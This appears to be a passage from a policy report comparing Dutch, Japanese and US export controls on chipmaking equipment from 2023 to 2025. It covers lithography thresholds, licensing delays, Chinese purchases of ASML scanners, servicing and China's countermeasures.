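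A government that uses Article 9 must notify the European Commission and the other member states and give its reasons, according to Steptoe's *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter into Force*. Under Article 10, the others can then require licences for the same items. No country had yet used this provision, and Schreinemacher doubted that many would do so soon, because few member states make such machines. The Commission first published a compilation of national lists on 20 October 2023, seven weeks after the Dutch rule took effect (University of Liège, 2023). Because the Dutch order covers exports from the EU but not movements within it, someone could in theory have sent a machine to another member state and exported it from there, but ASML's machines are too large and complicated for this to have been a serious risk.

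Schreinemacher signed the order on 23 June, and the government gazette, the Staatscourant, published it on 30 June. The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) bans the export of listed tools without the minister's licence. Schreinemacher expected 24 applications at first and then 20 a year, and estimated that the paperwork would initially cost companies €188,000 to €334,000. Hogan Lovells' *New Dutch export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* explains that exporters can apply for global licences as well as individual ones, which is probably one reason these numbers are low for a rule that covers every destination outside the EU. Companies could apply from 1 August, a month before the rule took effect.

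### Rules that name no country

Both governments insisted that their rules had no particular target, but few people believed them. Jiji Press reported in the headline of *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) that the Japanese rule was made with exports to China in mind. *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (2023) records an exchange in which Eppink, a member of the Dutch parliament for the right-wing party JA21, asked Schreinemacher why her letter had not mentioned China. She replied that Dutch export control policy was country-neutral and that officials weighed each application by the product, its possible uses, the end user and the destination. Eppink asked whether a clear line would work better than case-by-case decisions, which might create grey areas. Schreinemacher answered that two sales to the same country could carry different risks.

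Neutral wording fitted the system both countries already used. The Dutch and Japanese national lists grew out of the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose founding document rules out controls directed against any state or group of states. Neutral wording also gave China less to object to, but it meant that exporters needed permission even for sales to friendly countries, which is why Japan provided bulk licences. The text didn't show how many Chinese orders either government would refuse, so Washington had to rely on later licence decisions, most of which would stay confidential.

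CISTEC argued that the existing export control agreements were designed to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms and to keep weapons from terrorists, not to restrain a major power that wanted to overturn the international order by force. If that was now the purpose, it said, the Japanese government should explain the threat in more detail so that companies would understand why they had to give up sales.

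### How the lithography threshold works

The most valuable machines in either rule were ASML's immersion scanners, and the value of K in the formula for feature size determined whether the rules covered them. The Dutch order and the Japanese draft both use the American formula, with K set at 0.25, and require a licence for machines that come out at 45 nm or less. An immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35 comes out at 35.7 nm, so it needs a licence. The Wassenaar list had the same 45 nm limit but set K at 0.35, which put the same machine at 50.0 nm and outside the control. This agrees with Allen and Benson's finding that the Wassenaar test reached only EUV machines. At an aperture of 1.35, any K above about 0.315 gives a result over 45 nm.

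The lower K is also closer to what the machines can do. Flaherty, in *ASML sees export controls on latest DUV lithography equipment*, gives the resolution of ASML's NXT:2000i as 38 nm, which corresponds to a K of about 0.27. The old formula gave 50 nm for the same machine. The physical limit for printing dense lines in a single exposure is a K of 0.25. Neither the old K nor the new one accounts for multi-patterning.

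With K at 0.25, the 45 nm limit also separates immersion machines from dry ones. A lens working in air cannot have a numerical aperture above 1, so a dry machine using 193 nm light can reach 48.25 nm at best, just outside the limit. Meeting the limit takes an aperture of at least 1.07, which requires water or another liquid between the lens and the wafer. The governments could therefore describe immersion scanners without using the word "immersion", and manufacturers could not escape the rule by improving a dry lens.

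The feature-size test alone would have covered ASML's whole immersion range. The Dutch narrowed it by adding a second condition, a maximum "dedicated chuck overlay" of 1.50 nm, and a scanner needs a licence only if it meets both. The chuck is the table that holds the wafer, and the limit applies to the overlay error when the same machine prints both patterns. ASML said that its NXT:2000i and later immersion systems met both conditions. Its older immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, have the same aperture but less precise overlay, and remained outside the Dutch order.

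Whether the Dutch limit of 1.50 nm covers a machine depends on which type of overlay is measured. Flaherty also mentions a 2.5 nm figure for the NXT:2000i, but wrongly treats it as a feature size. The figure is for cross-matching overlay, the error when different machines print successive layers, which is larger than the error when one machine prints them all. If the Dutch had applied their limit to cross-matching overlay, the NXT:2000i would not have been controlled.

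The overlay limit, the main concession to ASML in the Dutch order, stopped sales of the machines best suited to advanced production but left the next best on sale. The limit made some technical sense because multi-patterning depends on precise alignment. But a chipmaker with a less precise scanner can still use multi-patterning if it accepts more faulty chips, which a state-supported company may be willing to do.

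Japan's draft had no overlay limit, so its text covered more immersion scanners than the Dutch order. CISTEC asked METI to add a limit, arguing that a future international agreement would probably need one. The difference had little effect on China's supply because Nikon sells so few immersion machines, but it meant that two allies with the same understanding were applying different tests to competing products.

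### What the three lists covered

Japan's list is much longer than the Dutch one because its industry makes tools for most steps in chip production. METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023) divides the 23 Japanese items into six groups: 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The Dutch list has six equipment entries: immersion scanners, three kinds of deposition tool, EUV pellicles, and the machines that make pellicles. A pellicle is a thin membrane that keeps dust off the mask, the plate that carries the circuit pattern. Both countries also require licences for related software and technology.

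The American list of October 2022 covered 11 types of deposition tool. CISTEC estimates that a single Japanese entry, which includes machines for plating cobalt, covers at least 95% of that list. With this entry, Japan addressed the American fear of backfilling. Japan's ten other deposition entries had no counterpart on the American list, so Nishimura's claim that the Japanese measure differed from the American one was true of its contents, whatever its origin.

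Some entries are so alike that officials must have compared texts. Both countries control plasma tools that fill gaps less than 25 nm wide between metal lines, without leaving holes, using an insulator with a dielectric constant below 3.3. Japan's entry covers gaps more than 50 nm deep, while the Dutch entry covers gaps at least as deep as they are wide. A tool that can fill only gaps 20 nm wide and 30 nm deep would therefore need a licence for export from the Netherlands but, under this entry, not from Japan. Few products may meet only one definition, but companies that sell from both countries had to check each tool against both.

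The American list of October 2022 did not include immersion scanners. The United States added them in a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023, with the same K and feature size as the Dutch order. Both rules covered scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, but the American rule also covered those up to 2.40 nm, which brought in the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The alignment lag was therefore negative for the newer scanners, since the Dutch rule came 77 days before the matching American one, but the United States again moved first on the two older models. The usual account that the allies spent 2023 catching up with the United States applies to deposition tools but not to the most precise immersion scanners.

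At least five of the 23 Japanese items concern only EUV production: pellicles, the machines that make them, and tools for coating EUV masks, inspecting them, and applying light-sensitive material to wafers. Chinese companies had no commercial EUV scanners, so these entries had little immediate effect in China. CISTEC questioned the control on pellicles for this reason, pointing out that a pellicle is useless without a scanner. The best defence of these entries is that they make it harder for China to build its own EUV production over time and cost Japanese companies little in lost sales.

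The table compares the three sets of rules as they stood in September 2023.

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed equipment | 11 types of deposition tool | 23 items across six groups | Six equipment entries |
| Immersion scanners | Not on the new list | 45 nm or less; no overlay limit in the draft | 45 nm or less and overlay of 1.50 nm or less |
| Destinations | China | All, with bulk licences for 42 | All outside the EU |
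| Unlisted tools for advanced Chinese plants | Licence needed | No special control | No special control |
| Citizens' support for advanced Chinese plants | Licence needed | No special control | No special control |
| Review policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned plants | No presumption of denial | Case by case |

### End uses, servicing and licence decisions

The last three rows of the table matter more than the length of the lists. In February 2023, before either ally had published its text, former US export control official Kevin Wolf told the Senate that he expected three gaps: the allies would not restrict their citizens' support for advanced chipmaking in China, blacklist particular Chinese companies, or control supplies for China's own toolmakers. Japanese and Dutch companies could therefore sell goods and services that their American competitors could not. CSIS quoted his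 testimony in 2025 as an accurate account of the rules that followed.

Suppose a Chinese plant makes 14 nm chips and wants an ordinary etching tool that is on no country's control list. An American company needs a licence to sell it one because of what the plant makes, and the Commerce Department would presumably refuse. A Japanese company can ship a similar tool without applying for a licence, unless it has reason to suspect a link to weapons or the military. Such a sale would be backfilling, which the understanding was meant to prevent, although it would involve an ordinary tool rather than one of the 11 advanced types.

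Legal powers partly explained the gap. The EU and its member states had no system for blacklisting foreign companies except through sanctions, and Japan's list of foreign end users covered weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Allied controls on end uses and services were similarly narrow. The United States had worked within similar limits by declaring that support for advanced chipmaking could amount to support for weapons of mass destruction, but the allies did not accept that interpretation.

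CISTEC gave a practical argument against the American approach. An exporter can check a machine against the specifications in a list, but an end-use control requires it to find out what a customer will do with the machine, and Chinese laws restrict the transfer abroad of information about uses and users. Exporters would find it even harder to judge whether chips from a plant would end up in military command or surveillance systems. CISTEC did not want a weaker system, and asked METI to draw up a list of dangerous buyers. This would give companies a clear answer, and official backing if China objected to a refused sale. CISTEC believed existing Japanese law allowed such a list, which suggests at least one of Wolf's three gaps was a choice.

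Controls limited to exports from one country can also fail when companies move production. In 2019 Japan tightened licensing for certain chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, and some Japanese firms began making them at subsidiaries in South Korea. CSIS, citing a World Bank analysis, uses this case to warn about controls that lack an equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule. The comparison is weaker for lithography because a company can move a chemical process more easily than the supply chain for an immersion scanner, which depends on thousands of specialised parts.

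Servicing was a more immediate question, since Chinese plants already had many Japanese and Dutch machines. Both the Japanese and Dutch rules cover specially designed parts and accessories. CISTEC feared that METI might block spare parts for machines already delivered, or deliveries under signed contracts. It asked METI to agree on a common approach with the Dutch, who faced the same problem. Schreinemacher told Eppink that staff from the Netherlands always had to help install and adjust an advanced machine, and that this required export licences. Her answer covered new installations, not repairs to older scanners. The American rule stopped US persons from working on unlisted machines in advanced Chinese plants, but neither allied rule placed the same limit on Dutch or Japanese engineers.

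The allies also left themselves more freedom over licences. A July 2023 Reuters report cited by CSIS said that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial. The Dutch promised to judge each case separately. In principle, the first-round rules let either government refuse every Chinese application, which would have amounted to an American-style ban, or approve most of them.

### Where the time went

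The timetable below counts from the American rule of 7 October 2022 and from the understanding of 27 January 2023.

| Date | Step | Days after US rule | Days after understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2023 | Dutch letter to parliament | 152 | 40 |
| 31 March | Japan publishes draft | 175 | 63 |
| 29 April | Japanese comment period ends | 204 | 92 |
| 23 May | Japan issues ordinance | 228 | 116 |
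| 23 June | Dutch minister signs order | 259 | 147 |
| 30 June | Netherlands publishes order | 266 | 154 |
| 23 July | Japanese rule takes effect | 289 | 177 |
| 1 August | Dutch licence applications open | 298 | 186 |
| 1 September | Dutch rule takes effect | 329 | 217 |

Very little of this delay was legally required. Japanese administrative law normally requires at least 30 days of public comment on an ordinance, and METI allowed exactly 30, counting the first and last days. The two months between issue and entry into force seem to have been a courtesy to exporters rather than a legal minimum. The other 87 days went on preparing the draft and considering the comments.

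The Dutch delay between publication and entry into force followed government policy. Schreinemacher wrote that she had taken account of the "minimum introduction period", which is two months according to a Tweede Kamer paper from the 2009–2010 session. The rule is part of the drafting directions that government lawyers are supposed to follow, according to the Staatscourant (2022), and is not itself a statute. Under the same policy, ministerial orders normally take effect on the first day of a quarter. After publication on 30 June, the first such date that allowed two months' notice was 1 October. The government chose 1 September instead, which kept the two months' notice and brought the order into force a month earlier.

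The longest stage was the 107 days between the Dutch letter and the minister's signature, which no fixed procedure explains. Officials had to write the technical annex, and Schreinemacher had promised to keep consulting companies and European partners. Japan took less time after its first announcement because it announced a complete draft, while the Dutch announced only a plan. It is unclear how much of the difference came from drafting and how much from politics, since the Dutch did not say when they settled the thresholds.

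Raimondo had warned in 2022 that it could take up to nine months to bring the allies in. Japan and the Netherlands both published their rules within that time, but Japan's took effect 16 days after it ended and the Netherlands' 56 days after. CSIS concluded in 2025 that a lack of legal powers could not fully explain the allies' slowness. The timetable supports this conclusion, but it does not show whether the allies lacked the will or the United States handled the diplomacy badly.

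The American procedure was faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited urgency, put most of its controls into force within days and took comments afterwards. Japan could have started its controls 61 days sooner by applying its ordinance on the day of issue, and the Netherlands 63 days sooner by doing the same on publication. But companies would then have had no time to apply for licences or deal with signed contracts. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* presents the notice period as a benefit, quoting Schreinemacher's wish to give companies "the time they need to adapt". The notice period also gave their Chinese customers two months to take delivery.

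## What China did while the allied rules were pending

Chinese chipmakers had almost eleven months between the American rule and the Dutch one, and they knew from press reports which machines were likely to be restricted next. They began ordering early. At the start of 2023, before Japan had begun to draft its rule, Japanese toolmakers were receiving unusually large orders from China. An unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that fear of further restrictions was part of the reason, and dealers in second-hand machines reported many more enquiries. The newspaper found little hard data on stockpiling then. By the summer, customs figures showed a surge in imports from the Netherlands but hardly any surge in imports from Japan.

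### Imports and sales, 2022 to 2024

The Federal Reserve's *Developments in Chinese Chipmaking* (2025) includes a monthly index of China's chip-tool imports from the two countries. Imports were low in the base month, January 2023, which makes the later rise look steeper than it was. The table shows the index by quarter, rescaled so that the 2022 average is 100.

| Quarter | From the Netherlands | From Japan |
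|---|---|---|
| January–March 2022 | 125 | 113 |
| April–June 2022 | 106 | 95 |
| July–September 2022 | 75 | 111 |
| October–December 2022 | 95 | 81 |
| January–March 2023 | 89 | 95 |
| April–June 2023 | 217 | 85 |
| July–September 2023 | 399 | 119 |
| October–December 2023 | 392 | 127 |

Imports from the Netherlands more than doubled in the spring of 2023, while the Dutch were still drafting their order, and nearly doubled again in the summer. They stayed at almost four times the 2022 level in the last quarter, after the order had taken effect. Imports from Japan ended the year only 27% above their 2022 average.

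The surge came late because machines take time to build, with six months to a year between order and delivery (TechNode, 2023). China's tool imports fell from $21.6 billion in the first seven months of 2022 to $18 billion in the same months of 2023, then rose to $25.9 billion in the same months of 2024, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Mobile World Live. In the third quarter of 2023, TechNode reports, total imports rose 93% from a year earlier and lithography imports nearly quadrupled. The Netherlands supplied about 30% of the total, twice its share two years before, while the American share fell from 17% to 9%.

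In January 2023 ASML expected to sell about €2.2 billion of equipment in China that year, or 14% of its revenue. By the end of July, Chinese customs had recorded imports of Dutch lithography machines worth more than that, according to Shen (2023). China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 24% in the second and 46% in the third. It was 39% in the fourth quarter, according to Counterpoint Research, and reached a record 49% in early 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chip equipment giant ASML misses orders forecast* (2024). ASML (2025) gives 47% for the third quarter of 2024 and 27% for the fourth. The full-year share rose from 29% in 2023 to 41% in 2024, which works out at roughly €6.4 billion and €8.9 billion.

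China's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue rose almost as sharply, from 23% in the year to March 2023 to 44% the next year and nearly 50% in the quarter after that, according to NBC DFW. It fell to 41% in July–September 2024, and the company expected it to drop into the 30s, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Cautions on Slowing Demand from China* (2024).

Shares of sales exaggerate the rise in Chinese buying, because customers elsewhere were cutting back. Fortune (2023) reports that China accounted for 43% of Tokyo Electron's sales in one quarter of 2023, up from 24% a year earlier. China's imports from Japan as a whole were only about 7% higher in July–September 2023 than in the same months of 2022. Fortune also attributes the company's Chinese sales to demand for less advanced machinery, which Japan had not restricted.

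### Stockpiling or ordinary expansion

ASML's chief executive, Wennink, told investors that the company was catching up on old orders from China, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). He said Chinese customers had ordered most of their 2023 machines in 2022. For two years, ASML had delivered well under half of what they wanted because worldwide demand exceeded supply, but it could fill their orders when customers elsewhere postponed deliveries in 2023. He said the machines were for "mature and mid-critical nodes".

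This explains when the machines arrived better than why Chinese companies ordered them. Customers may have placed some of the 2022 orders after Bloomberg revealed the American request in July, or after the American rule in October, but Wennink did not say how many. It may also be hard to infer a motive from an order, since a chipmaker could buy the same machines because it feared a ban or because it was growing.

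There is good evidence that many buyers were expanding. Federal Reserve figures show that spending on chip plant construction in China rose from $8.3 billion in 2022 to $13.8 billion in 2023, and a company that only wanted to hoard machines would not need new plants. But there was hoarding too. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that in July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, expected Chinese purchases to fall because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. CSIS infers that many of the machines had not yet been installed. A month later, an executive at Lam Research said Chinese customers were stocking up.

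Stockpiling does not seem to explain the whole surge, because China's total tool imports kept rising afterwards. They grew 17% in 2024 to $49.2 billion (Silverado Policy Accelerator, *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, 2025) and reached a record $51.1 billion in 2025 (Silverado Policy Accelerator, *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025*, 2026). China's share of ASML's sales did fall at the end of 2024, so Chinese firms probably bought some lithography machines earlier than they otherwise would have, during a longer expansion.

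Customs data cannot show which of the imported machines the allies were about to restrict. *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (David and Stewart, 2024) counts lithography equipment under two Chinese tariff lines, neither of which separates immersion machines from dry ones. Its wider set of codes also includes some equipment for making solar panels, and some goods reach China through Singapore or Hong Kong. The analysis puts 2023 imports at $42.5 billion. Hsiao's *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands* cites $27.4 billion for machines that make integrated circuits.

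Prices are better evidence of which machines China bought. In November 2023 China imported 16 Dutch lithography machines for $762.7 million, about ten times the value of a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%*. That is about $48 million each. ASML's accounts for 2023 imply an average price of roughly €72 million for an immersion machine and €12 million for a krypton fluoride one. A batch with about half of each type would cost what China paid, so immersion machines probably accounted for most of the spending.

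The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained toolmakers' records that provide the best evidence on individual models. China took 26% of ASML's immersion machines in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. ASML sold 125 of them in 2023 and 129 in 2024, so about 56 went to China in 2023 and about 90 in 2024. Chinese orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while those for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero.

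These figures allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. If nearly all the machines that went to China in 2024 were NXT:1980is, then about 30 of the 56 in 2023 were too. That leaves about 25 of the newer models that the Dutch order covered. The true number could be quite different, because machines ordered in one year may be delivered in another. But China seems to have bought far more of the older immersion machines in 2024 than of the newer ones during the rush. The overlay limit in the Dutch order, which left out the NXT:1980i, may therefore have mattered more than the months it took to write the order.

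### Deliveries under Dutch licences

Some of the newer machines reached China after the Dutch rule took effect on 1 September 2023 because the Dutch government had licensed the shipments. According to Reuters' *ASML restricted from shipping some chip-making gear to China* (2024), ASML held licences to send its three best immersion models to Chinese firms and expected to keep delivering until the end of 2023. The licences gave Chinese firms up to 122 more days to receive these machines, on top of the 329 days between the American and Dutch rules. Unlike the two months' notice before the Dutch rule took effect, this extra time depended on individual applications that the government could have refused.

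The Dutch government cut the delivery period slightly short. On 1 January 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) announced that the government had "recently" withdrawn part of a licence for shipping the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i in 2023. The company said that this affected a small number of Chinese customers and would not materially change its results for the year. DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) prices the machines at €80 million to €90 million each and cites a Bloomberg report that the United States had pressed for the withdrawal. Since the licence covered only 2023, the withdrawal can only have stopped the last few deliveries.

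The Dutch licence requirement had been in force for four months by 1 January 2024, when a ban began according to some outlets, including DutchNews.nl. The published rule had not changed, but ASML no longer expected to get licences. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors that none would be available in 2024 for the NXT:2000i and later models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024). New American restrictions would also prevent a handful of advanced plants from getting the two older models. The Dutch foreign ministry still said that it judged each application separately, as ThePrint (2024) reported. In practice, its case-by-case policy had become a ban on the newest machines.

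TechNode (2024) reports that ASML had expected the restrictions to cut its Chinese sales by 10 to 15% in 2024. Instead, sales rose by about 40%. In January and February alone, China imported 32 Dutch lithography systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket*, which describes the country's equipment purchases as mostly for mature production.

### SMIC's 7 nm chips and the need for servicing

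On 29 August 2023, three days before the Dutch rule took effect, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had certainly made with foreign machines. According to Federal Reserve data, SMIC had reached the 6–7 nm range by early 2022, almost four years after TSMC and several months before the American rule, so it must already have had suitable scanners by then. Faster action by the allies in 2023 would not have prevented the phone, which looked like proof that the controls had failed, but it might have limited how many such chips SMIC could make later.

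The committee says that ASML's newer immersion models can make 5 nm chips and in some cases 3 nm ones, though more of them would probably be faulty, and that the NXT:1980i can make 7 nm chips in large volumes. ASML has accepted that SMIC could reach 5 nm and perhaps 3 nm through multi-patterning. ASML's current chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, called this economically unsustainable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*. He has an interest in playing down what his machines can do in China, but the low yields that the American Enterprise Institute cites for SMIC are consistent with his claim.

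Chipmakers also need continuing help from toolmakers, which install and repair the equipment they sell, train staff and solve production problems. Industry sources told CSIS that before October 2022 this help sometimes included paid research on advanced production processes for Chinese clients. The American limit on such help did not bind Dutch or Japanese engineers.

According to the House committee, ASML has a repair centre in Beijing and is reportedly upgrading it. In 2023 and 2024 the company applied for several US licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers the committee links to Huawei. The United States had approved none of the applications the committee saw. But most of ASML's exports do not need US approval, so the company could still service many machines from the Netherlands.

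The allies could limit the damage from their delay by restricting servicing. They cannot recall a scanner they let China buy in 2023, but they could make it less productive by withholding parts and engineers. This is one reason servicing became part of the 2026 dispute over the MATCH Act. The effect would be gradual, since Chinese firms have stockpiled spare parts as well as machines and can learn to do some of the servicing themselves.

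### How far tool limits still hold back Chinese AI chips

The best argument for the controls is that China makes few AI chips. In 2025 the House committee reported an American government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Press reports put the figure at the equivalent of 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's most powerful chip at the time. One analysis estimated as many as 800,000, but projected that production would fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if China remained short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI chips need. American companies expected to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. That is 17 to 70 times Huawei's estimated output, and many of the American chips were two to four times as powerful as the 910C.

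The committee also found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown little since the United States put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020 and restricted chipmaking tool sales to the whole country in 2022. According to the Federal Reserve, China had 30% of the world's capacity for chips at 28 nm and above in the third quarter of 2023, but none at 5 nm and below. The refusal to sell China EUV machines, which involved no alignment lag, probably explains much of this.

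These output figures do not isolate the effect of the 2023 rules, though. The high estimate for 2025 depends on a memory stockpile that may have been acquired in breach of export controls. In the 2026 forecast, the main limit is memory, not the logic chips that SMIC prints with immersion scanners. We don't know how many Ascend chips Huawei would have made if the Dutch and Japanese had kept selling everything except EUV machines.

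Critics of the controls can point to how much equipment China could still buy. The five biggest toolmakers sold it $38 billion in equipment and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, and 59% of the lithography machines ASML sold went to China. Chinese imports from Japan rose from $11.1 billion in 2023, by David and Stewart's figures, to $14.3 billion in 2024, the first full year of the Japanese controls, according to TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025). If SMIC and its partners move enough of their older scanners to 7 nm production, their 2025 output will understate what they can make later.

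The committee also found a pattern close to backfilling. Between 2022 and 2024, the three big American toolmakers cut their sales to Chinese companies already on US restricted lists by 56%, to $786 million. ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled theirs, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion. Tokyo Electron's sales are stronger evidence of backfilling than ASML's, because Tokyo Electron competes directly with American firms. Many of the machines were probably for ordinary chips, and the committee did not accuse either company of breaking the law.

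Another objection is that the controls pushed China to build its own tools, but replacing foreign tools was official policy long before 2022. A 2015 government roadmap set a target of Chinese immersion machines by 2025, which China missed commercially. Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6% of the home market in 2023 by CSIS's count, and 15% by an estimate from the research firm Bernstein. The House committee also cites reports that SMIC is testing a Chinese prototype DUV machine. However, CSIS found that research spending by Chinese toolmakers grew more slowly after 2021, though still fast, and suggests that the rush to buy foreign machines may have temporarily taken orders away from them.

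CSIS concludes that the controls made the equipment China buys less advanced and moved some demand to other countries, but probably did not change overall demand. That conclusion fits the evidence best. The controls have helped keep China's output of the most advanced chips low, but have left it free to build up a large stock of machines that can make slightly older ones.

### Chinese countermeasures

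China responded by restricting exports of gallium and germanium. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch order appeared in the Staatscourant, its commerce ministry announced that exporters would need licences for both metals from 1 August. Manufacturers use them in some kinds of chip, fibre-optic cable and infrared equipment, and China produces nearly all the world's newly refined gallium. The ministry cited national security and said it was not targeting any country. The Japanese and Dutch governments had said much the same about their own controls.

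Neither ally changed its announced timetable. The Chinese measure came too late to be a fair test of whether retaliation could have stopped them, and it was probably more a warning about further rounds. China protested again when the Dutch withdrew part of ASML's licence, and foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin called on the Netherlands to protect both countries' common interests. ASML still did not expect licences for its newest scanners.

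China's later measures were tougher. On 3 December 2024, a day after a new American chip rule took effect, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but not to Japan or the Netherlands. In April 2025, during a dispute over American tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements to any country. Licensing lets Chinese officials delay supplies to one country without announcing a ban, much as Dutch officials could stop sales of ASML's newest scanners without changing their export control order.

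Fear of Chinese retaliation affected the allies more clearly before China acted than afterward. It helped keep the January 2023 understanding unpublished and may have prolonged the talks that led to it.

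## The later rounds, October 2023 to 2025

The 2023 Dutch order left out ASML's older immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and Chinese companies bought them in large numbers. The United States moved to cover these models less than two months after the order took effect.

### How Washington reached the older scanners

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its second set of chip-tool controls on 17 October 2023. The controls took effect on 17 November, so exporters had a month's notice this time. BIS also answered 43 public comments on its October 2022 rule. Many commenters had objected that the United States was acting alone and would drive foreign companies to design American parts out of their products. BIS replied that the threat was too urgent to wait for formal agreement among many countries.

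In much of the rule, the United States was catching up with its allies. The American list of 2022 had covered only deposition tools, and the bureau now added equipment for etching, cleaning, annealing (heat treatment) and inspection. Japan had controlled all of these groups since 23 July, 117 days before the American rule took effect. Both lists have three kinds of cleaning tool, one kind of heat-treatment tool and one kind of inspection tool.

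Neither the Dutch order nor ordinary American law covered exports of the older scanners from the Netherlands. The 25% threshold for American parts usually kept such exports outside American control, and it had prevented Washington from blocking the EUV sale on its own in 2019. For scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, the bureau cut the threshold to zero if the machine would be used to make advanced chips. An NXT:1980i with a single American part then needed an American licence to go to an advanced Chinese plant, but not to an ordinary one.

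The only exception to the zero threshold was for machines that the exporting country had on its own control list. The bureau did not set a zero threshold for the newer scanners, presumably because the Dutch already controlled them. The Dutch could therefore end American jurisdiction over the older models by adding them to their list. They did not have to copy the American licence policy, so in principle they could then approve a sale that Washington would have refused.

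### Why The Hague took the licences back

For ten months ASML needed Dutch licences for its newest immersion scanners and American licences for some sales of its older ones, even when it shipped them from the Netherlands. ASML disclosed in January 2024 that it had also had to ask the US government to clarify which Chinese plants the American rule covered. According to Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government*, the company struggled to keep up with the two systems, and members of the Dutch parliament asked what the arrangement meant for the country's sovereignty.

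The government ended this with an order that took effect on 7 September 2024, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024). The order adds one lithography entry, for scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, and keeps the earlier feature-size test. The limits are the same as the American ones, and the Dutch also adopted American wording, according to *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a Reuters story reposted by XM. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) welcomed the change as a way to harmonise licensing. The company told investors to expect no financial effect, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls; ASML Expects No Impact*.

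The Dutch regained the power to decide each application, but they did so by accepting Washington's definition of which machines mattered. This only partly supports a Bloomberg report, relayed by TrendForce, that they were trying to take the initiative instead of following the United States.

The Dutch control was also formally wider than the American one it replaced, because it required a licence for every destination outside the EU, whatever chips the buyer made. The ministry still expected only nine additional applications at first and five a year afterwards. About 90 ASML immersion machines went to China in 2024, most of them probably the NXT:1980i model, so a typical licence must have covered many machines unless officials expected the trade to collapse. ASML's forecast suggests that officials did not expect a collapse.

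Reinette Klever, by then the trade minister, insisted that the measure controlled exports without restricting them. In written answers to two members of the liberal party VVD, she repeated that the policy was country-neutral (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America*, 2024). Asked about the American role, she said only that the Netherlands had intensive contacts with countries inside and outside the EU, including the United States. China's commerce ministry, by contrast, complained that Washington was coercing other countries to preserve its "global hegemony" (Van Gerven, *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*, 2024).

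The alignment lag for the older scanners was 295 days, only slightly shorter than the 329 days for the first Dutch order. The lag did less damage than its length suggests because American licensing covered sales to advanced Chinese plants throughout, but other Chinese plants could keep buying the machines freely.

### One day's notice

Klever signed the order on 2 September 2024, the Staatscourant published it on 6 September, and it took effect the next day, five days after he signed it. In 2023 the time from signing to taking effect had been 70 days, because the government gave companies two months to prepare.

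The same kind of ministerial order, under the same decree, can therefore bind exporters almost at once. Of the 295 days the Netherlands took to match the American rule on older scanners, 290 passed before the minister signed the order. Drafting cannot explain much of that time either, because the new entry differs from the existing one only in a single pair of numbers.

But a quick start was unusually easy here. According to the Staatscourant note, the government skipped the notice period to spare industry significant disadvantages. The note does not name them, but the obvious one was that each day of delay kept ASML under two licensing systems. Officials had consulted the companies concerned while preparing the order, very few firms made such machines, and existing licences stayed valid until they expired. A one-day start would be harsher for a tool that nobody had controlled before, since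 companies might have machines packed for shipment and no licence to send them.

The Dutch government returned to a long notice period with its next order, which it published on 15 January 2025 and brought into force 76 days later, on 1 April, so that companies could prepare. This followed its usual policy on notice periods and start dates. It justified the long notice period as good for industry, just as it had justified the short one in September 2024. Neither period was the legal minimum for a security emergency, and no Dutch chip-tool order has yet shown what the government would do if acting quickly hurt the companies.

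### Japan's revision of 2024

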